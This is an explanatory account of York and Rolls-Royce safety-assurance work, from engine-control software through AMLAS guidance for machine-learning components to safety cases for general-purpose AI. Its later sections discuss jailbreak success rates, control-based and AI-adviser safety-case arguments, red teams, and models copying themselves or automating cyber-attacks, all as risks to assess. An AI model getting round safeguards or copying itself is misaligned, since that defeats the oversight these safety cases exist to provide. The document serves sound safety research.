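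The analyser can also compare the code with a written statement of which inputs should affect which outputs. But the same tool generated both the code and the statement, so one fault could corrupt both in the same way. Hutchesson therefore proposed generating them by different routes.

### The end of the York centre

The thesis thanks McDermid and colleagues at the company, but no York research centre. The Rolls-Royce centre may already have closed by then, though no exact closing date is public. McDermid's biography still called him its director in 2003, but by April 2015 his website listed the centre under "Historic Research Projects". That title shows that McDermid regarded the work as over, but it doesn't quite prove that Rolls-Royce had ended the centre.

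The centre seems more likely to have ended gradually than suddenly. According to the company description carried by The Auto Channel, Rolls-Royce never let a centre's forward programme fall below three years, so that its director could recruit and keep good staff. York had also begun working in larger partnerships long before 2015. From 1998 to 2006, McDermid led a defence and aerospace partnership on high-integrity real-time systems, which overlapped with the centre for at least five years.

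Later projects with Rolls-Royce relied more on public money and consortia. York gained access to more companies, but usually for only a few years at a time, whereas the old arrangement had given one subject a long-term sponsor.

### SECT-AIR and the price of a line of code

SECT-AIR was a three-year project, begun in July 2016, to make aerospace software cheaper and quicker to develop. Rolls-Royce co-ordinated nine companies and three universities. *SECT-AIR*, a paper by Paige, Zolotas, McDermid and colleagues, puts the project's budget at £10.1 million. The companies and the Aerospace Technology Institute funded it jointly, with the public money coming through Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. A grant table in *Epsilon*, York's 2021 statement to the national research assessment (REF) about its modelling software, lists £4,958,847 for the project. This was presumably the public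 contribution, in which case the companies paid slightly more than half.

According to Paige and colleagues, safety-related code could cost upwards of 150 dollars a line, and the amount of it in avionics was doubling about every four years. At 150 dollars a line, a program of 300,000 lines, roughly the size of the applications in Hutchesson's thesis, would cost 45 million dollars. Companies would have to halve the cost per line every four years to keep the total constant. The paper gives no source for either figure, and the 150 dollars is not an average. Still, the companies evidently thought the problem serious enough to spend their own money on it.

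Avionics companies have to meet the same standard whatever they spend, so they cannot lower the price by accepting more faults, as developers of ordinary software can. The project therefore concentrated on automation. Its plans included shared software architectures, reusable requirements, better testing and cheaper certification of new processors. York worked on models, meaning structured descriptions of a design that tools can use to generate code and documents. One aim was to generate the outline of a safety case from a design model, because companies usually write safety cases by hand at considerable expense.

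Early results included surveys of industry practice, as well as software that connected companies' older design tools to Epsilon, York's open-source toolkit for working with models. Zolotas, Hoyos Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), including Hutchesson, described the connection between Epsilon and a commercial UML tool that Rolls-Royce used. The project planned to judge its case studies by how much automation had increased. This is easier to measure than cost, but a company can automate a task without saving much money.

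Rapita Systems, one of the partners, sells tools for testing and timing critical software. McDermid was its chairman from January 2014 to November 2023, throughout the project. Rapita began as a spin-out of York's computer science department, and its timing tool came from a 2002 to 2004 project in the department's Real-Time Systems Research Group. Fixed priority scheduling depends on estimates of the longest time that a program could take, which the tool produces by combining measurements taken during tests with an analysis of the code's structure.

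Rapita Systems credits SECT-AIR with speeding up the development of its testing software and opening "large business opportunities". The paper on SECT-AIR lists only McDermid's York affiliation, but readers should know that he also chaired Rapita, which stood to gain from the research. The paper reports no results for Rapita's products, so there is little that his chairmanship could have biased.

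### The modelling partnerships

York and Rolls-Royce ran two Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, in which a university places a researcher inside a company, from 2018 to 2021 and from 2022 to 2025. Innovate UK and Rolls-Royce shared the cost. Dimitris Kolovos and Antonio Garcia-Dominguez led the academic side of the second. McDermid continued to work with the company on other subjects. In *Binding Fault Logic to System Design*, Clegg, Stamp and McDermid developed a way to add possible failures to a design model and trace how they spread from one function to another.

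The first partnership helped Rolls-Royce build CaMCOA Studio, a design tool for engine control and monitoring software. Engineers use it to model the sensors, processors and software components, and how they connect. For a temperature reading, for instance, they specify which converter supplies the voltage and how to scale it into degrees. Engineers had previously written this information as text. The tool now generates Simulink models and C code from the engineers' model. The second partnership aimed to move the tool to the web, so that several people could edit a model at once.

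By 2024 the tool had more than 50 users and Rolls-Royce was using it on two production engines, as Ali, Kolovos and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing Domain-Specific High-Integrity Model-Based Tools*. They cut the time needed to check a model and generate code from several minutes to about one. Most of the delay had come from a single function that searched the whole model every time it ran. They also shortened the automated build and test process by more than 30 per cent. These changes make the tool less frustrating to use, but Ali and colleagues compare it with its own earlier versions and give no cost per line or per engine, so their results cannot show whether certified software became cheaper.

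Rolls-Royce has also extended the use of product families. Ley's *Our Journey Towards Model-Based Product Lines* describes a company programme to adopt them for all on-engine software and to reuse everything from early concepts to certification evidence. The organisation behind CaMCOA, like Hutchesson's project, has a core team that builds shared components and other teams that use them. The similarity suggests that the thesis had some influence, especially as Hutchesson was still at Rolls-Royce during SECT-AIR, but this is an inference.

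CaMCOA Studio originally kept its software and electronics descriptions in one file, which made it hard to review each part separately. The developers split the file so that a change to one model would not undermine the evidence already gathered for another. They also built an analyser that traces generated code back to the model, to speed up manual reviews. They hope eventually to qualify such tools under the aviation standards and stop reviewing the code by hand.

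Much of this rework was necessary because the developers had not fully considered aviation guidance as the tool grew from a research prototype into a product. In 1997, Kelly and colleagues had warned engine designers about much the same mistake. The structure underlying the models changed 43 times after 2021, and each change could require engineers to convert existing projects. In 2024 the development teams were still working towards certification of the engine software they had built with the tool.

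The partnerships also led to larger consortium projects. The University of York's *Model-Based Development of Aircraft Engine Control Systems* names two, HICLASS (£15.4 million) and SCHEME (£22.4 million). York's share of HICLASS was £975,347, according to Innovate UK's *Competition Results UK Aerospace Research and Technology Programme Batch 27* (2019). Rapita was also a HICLASS partner, with a grant of about £1.1 million.

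## From engine control to autonomous systems, 2018 to 2026

While colleagues at York built modelling tools with Rolls-Royce, McDermid turned to autonomous systems. In January 2018 he became director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million programme at York on how to show that robots, self-driving vehicles and other such systems are safe. The university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, funded it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy followed in 2024.

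### What autonomy changes

In his slides *Assuring Autonomy*, McDermid (2020) reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that face an open world, complex decisions and uncertainty. An engine controller acts without a person, but by that test it is automatic rather than autonomous, because engineers have worked out its responses beforehand.

A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian with every part in working order if its software mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow. Safety engineers traditionally asked what would happen if something failed and assumed that a system working as intended was safe, but that assumption is weaker for such cars. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how the car industry came to treat hazards that arise without a failure as a separate problem, the "safety of the intended function".

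In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Burton, Habli, Lawton, McDermid and colleagues described three gaps. The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what its designers have managed to specify. Traffic rules can require drivers to take care near a crossing and let them judge what that means, but the designers of a self-driving car have to define it in numbers beforehand. The other two gaps arise when a machine's decision causes harm, because it may be unclear who is morally responsible and who has to pay compensation.

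A conventional safety case largely records what engineers expected before the system went into service, and it can go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2019), McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed using machine learning to supply evidence for the safety case, so that engineers could update it as the system's behaviour evolved. This should keep the safety case closer to what the system does, but it also adds another learned model that people have to trust.

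### A pedestrian detector in AMLAS

York's guidance for machine-learning components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version. McDermid directed the programme that funded the work but is not one of its six authors. His clearest link to the text is the semantic gap, for which AMLAS cites the 2020 paper.

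AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use. Developers finish each of its six stages by filling in a standard argument in GSN, and they can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem later. Several of its examples concern a camera system that detects pedestrians at a crossing, though the figures vary between examples.

In the first stage, engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole car, which AMLAS takes as given, and work out what the detector must contribute. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. This requirement is not specific to neural networks or any other technology. If another kind of sensor also watches the crossing, engineers can set a less strict requirement for the detector.

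In the second stage, engineers turn the requirement into properties they can measure on an image. The detector must identify a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate them to within 5 pixels. It must also work in the lighting the car will meet and for people in any pose. Experts then review whether a detector that met these numbers would make the car safe, or engineers test one in a simulator.

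The third stage concerns data, because a trained model learns much of its behaviour from examples. The images must come from a camera placed roughly where the car's camera will be, at all times of day, and in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting. The labels must also follow rules, such as marking each pedestrian at the point nearest the road. Engineers could use JAAD, an open dataset of pedestrians, but it shows a limited range of crossings, so they might have to explain why it suits their car. The developers receive one set of images for training and another for their own tests, but they do not see a third set.

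Next, the developers train several candidate models and test them. If most of the errors occur in bright sunlight, the team might go back and collect more sunny images, because nobody can find and correct a faulty line in a neural network.

In the fifth stage, separate testers try the chosen model on the hidden images, picked to make it fail. If the developers could see these images, they could train the model to get them right without fixing the general weakness. The testers may also prove some properties mathematically. But a proof that the answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the detector will behave in rain.

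The last stage puts the model into the car. If engineers assumed daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark. The car must also tolerate the detector's mistakes, for example by going with the majority of several successive frames. Suppose the detector is right on 80 per cent of frames and its errors are independent. The chance that at least three frames out of five are right is

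10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

But successive frames show almost the same scene. A pedestrian whose coat blends into a hedge in one frame will probably blend into it in the next four, so the real gain would be smaller. The three processors in York's 1990s controller shared this weakness because they all ran the same program.

Hawkins and colleagues use the accuracy of 0.93 only as an illustration and do not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. They acknowledge that engineers cannot generally measure risk on the model itself. York's argument for the engine controller had a similar jump, from Level A to a failure rate. The jump is more explicit in AMLAS because developers must write down why they think the numbers are good enough. However, Hawkins and colleagues published the first version before trying the process on their planned case studies.

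AMLAS covers only the learned component, while its companion document, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022), covers the whole system. McDermid co-wrote both that document and the version that the new centre issued in July 2026 (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

### How much carries over from engines

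McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

Engineers can write down what a controller should do before they program it. They may get it wrong, as they did before the engine-test fire, but reviewers can check what they wrote for mistakes. Engineers use machine learning to detect pedestrians largely because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. DO-178C is mostly about whether code meets its requirements, so it gives much less guidance on a program whose requirements are partly hidden in its training data. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for written requirements. In oral evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models*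 (2023), McDermid pointed out that a self-driving car has to be better at detecting things close to it than things far away, and an average doesn't show whether it is.

An autonomous car's operating conditions are also harder to list than an engine controller's. The controller receives a limited number of physical readings, and PFS could record assumptions about them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. The car is still within its permitted operating conditions, but a normal training set is unlikely to include the scene.

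Past operating experience is also less reliable evidence for a learned model. York's 1990s argument could reuse timing requirements from similar engines with ten million hours of safe operation. A learned model may perform badly just because its surroundings have changed. AMLAS cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6 per cent of its training data, so its reported accuracy may not hold for women. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) includes "proven in use" among the common arguments for autonomous vehicles. For a learned model, that argument needs evidence that the new use resembles the old one in the ways that affect its performance, and engineers may not know what those are.

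The two technologies differ most in how they can be inspected. Reviewers at Rolls-Royce can read a controller's source code and run automatic checks on it. McDermid told the committee that he would learn nothing from looking at "2 million or 2 billion neuron weightings". Some tools measure which neurons fire during tests, but Hawkins and colleagues say this is not strictly analogous to measuring how much of a conventional program the tests have run.

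So the engine maker's argument from correct code mostly fails for the detector, but it still works for the ordinary software around it, including the light monitor, the majority vote and the handover to the driver. Engineers can also still start from the hazards, keep testers independent of developers, and avoid relying on a single component, and these methods become more important when nobody can check the model by reading it.

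### What McDermid told the Lords

McDermid gave evidence on 8 November 2023 and drew much of it from aviation. He said that pre-deployment testing was "necessary but far from sufficient", because large language models can behave in too many ways for testing alone to give confidence. He said most of the unsafe systems he had seen were bad ideas from the start. He described an aerospace standard under which engineers, before developing a concept, ask whether it would be safe, whether they could build it with available technology, and whether anyone would know how to assess it.

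He also recommended using redundant and diverse components, as aviation does, so that no single failure can be dangerous. McDermid thought this was possible with AI but "very ill-explored". He praised the aviation industry's practice of reporting problems openly and looking for underlying causes before blaming anyone.

McDermid's most detailed example was the 2014 failure of the British air traffic control system, which he had helped to examine. The designers found the bug in 45 minutes because they had built the system to be analysable. If they had simply restarted it, it would have failed in the same way. He wanted the same kind of diagnosis for language models, but said he did not know how to do it and did not think anybody else did.

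These statements show that aviation influenced McDermid's views on AI, but not how much the Rolls-Royce centre did, because his examples came from elsewhere in the industry. The assessment of concepts before development resembles the preliminary safety case of the 1990s, so the centre probably had some influence, but this is an inference. The inquiry's report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), refers to McDermid's evidence in paragraphs 177 and 185.

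### General-purpose models

A safety case covers a particular use and setting, but a general-purpose model has no single use. In their 2025 paper, McDermid, Jia and Habli call the traditional approach "downstream" safety, because it assesses a finished product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home might have to touch frail people, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, maintenance staff might be most at risk, and they would need a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy. "Upstream" safety is AI developers' work on what a model might be able to do in any setting, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

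McDermid and colleagues doubt that engineers can easily assess a component without knowing its use. One of them had advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing an actual design. Rolls-Royce's auditors had a similar worry about Hutchesson's reusable engine components, but those had only a few options each, while a language model has an enormous number of possible uses.

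McDermid and colleagues also compared the AI developers' test results with ordinary safety targets. At the time, attempts to get round a model's safeguards could succeed tens of per cent of the time, while a safety engineer might allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, or fewer. They did not conclude that the models were too dangerous to use, because the risk depends on the other safeguards between a bad output and a person. Six independent safeguards that each failed one time in ten would all fail at once only one time in a million. But safeguards built on the same model, or on models with the same training data, may well fail together.

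McDermid and colleagues borrowed a term from aircraft safety for the broadest dangers of AI. A "particular risk" is a failure in one part that can damage many others, and their standard example is an engine that bursts, as a Rolls-Royce engine did on an Airbus A380 in 2010. Debris from such a failure can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines that designers had treated as separate. The researchers put a model's ability to copy itself or automate cyber-attacks in the same category, and suggest that national AI regulators handle these risks while aviation, maritime and other specialist regulators deal with individual products.

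McDermid and colleagues were sceptical of some early proposals for frontier AI safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, had described four broad kinds of argument a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that existing controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that a trusted AI adviser judges it to be safe. McDermid and colleagues questioned how strong an argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. They called the proposal to rely on an AI adviser "highly questionable", because the adviser might share the model's faults. Clymer and colleagues were also cautious, rating sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems and giving none of them full marks on all three.

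The constructive part of the York paper adapts the hazard and operability study, an old method in which engineers go through a design and ask what would happen if, say, a flow were missing, unwanted, too large or of the wrong substance. McDermid and colleagues suggest that AI developers' findings could supply new questions. If a model does worse when its surroundings differ from its training data, the makers of a self-driving car could ask whether French and German road signs differ in size, and so in the distance at which the car can detect them. The researchers call the idea speculative, and expect engineers would need automated tools because general-purpose models are too large and change too quickly for the usual manual analysis.

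In the same year McDermid co-wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* with Habli, Hawkins and others. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper covers both narrow and general-purpose AI, and places the argument about the model inside a wider argument about the system and its ethical effects. McDermid was also one of many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025.

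### Objections to safety cases for machine learning

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because it was widely assumed that a type that had flown for decades was safe anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, cites both this review and *The BIG Argument*. Developers using AMLAS can also easily persuade themselves that a system is safe, because they help to choose the accuracy target and the data and then write the justifications for both.

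York's first answer is the hidden test set and the independent testers. McDermid and colleagues also see merit in another proposal from Clymer and colleagues, in which a "red team" tries to make the model fail, then writes a risk case for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. This would probably help, but only if the red team has enough access to the model and the regulator can tell which side is right. McDermid told the Lords that regulators would find AI a real challenge, in both resources and skills.

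A second objection is that the evidence may not cover new conditions. AMLAS illustrates the difficulty with a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations, and one more factor with five possible values would raise the total to 84,280. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They ask developers to find the missing combinations, explain why these do not matter, and monitor the system in use.

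Monitoring works best for conditions that somebody has thought of, such as darkness. Statistical checks can flag some other inputs unlike the training data, but the car must then respond safely. A human driver may not be ready to take over, and AMLAS warns that people can come to rely too much on automation. In his evidence to the Lords, McDermid said regulators could let developers learn from experience where mistakes are easy to detect and correct, but he wanted stricter approval before deployment where a mistake could kill people.

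Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that evaluators often compare an AI system with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. AMLAS allows such comparisons. In its example of a system that refers patients with eye disease, the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. This is useful evidence that the model may improve on current practice, but it doesn't show that 13 such errors are acceptable. The right answers used to judge a model are sometimes uncertain too. AMLAS cites a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when it was judged against labels that three specialists had settled by discussion instead of by majority vote.

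Lee and colleagues also object that an AI system may change after its owner has finished the safety case, because many products rely on a language model that another company can update without notice. York's reply is to keep the safety case up to date, as proposed in the 2019 framework, and under AMLAS developers repeat the deployment stage for each update. This works only if developers know about the update. McDermid told the Lords that the makers of closed models would need a duty to collaborate when problems arise, like the one the Law Commission had proposed for autonomous vehicles. This is less of a problem for engine makers, because no supplier can replace the software in a certified controller overnight.
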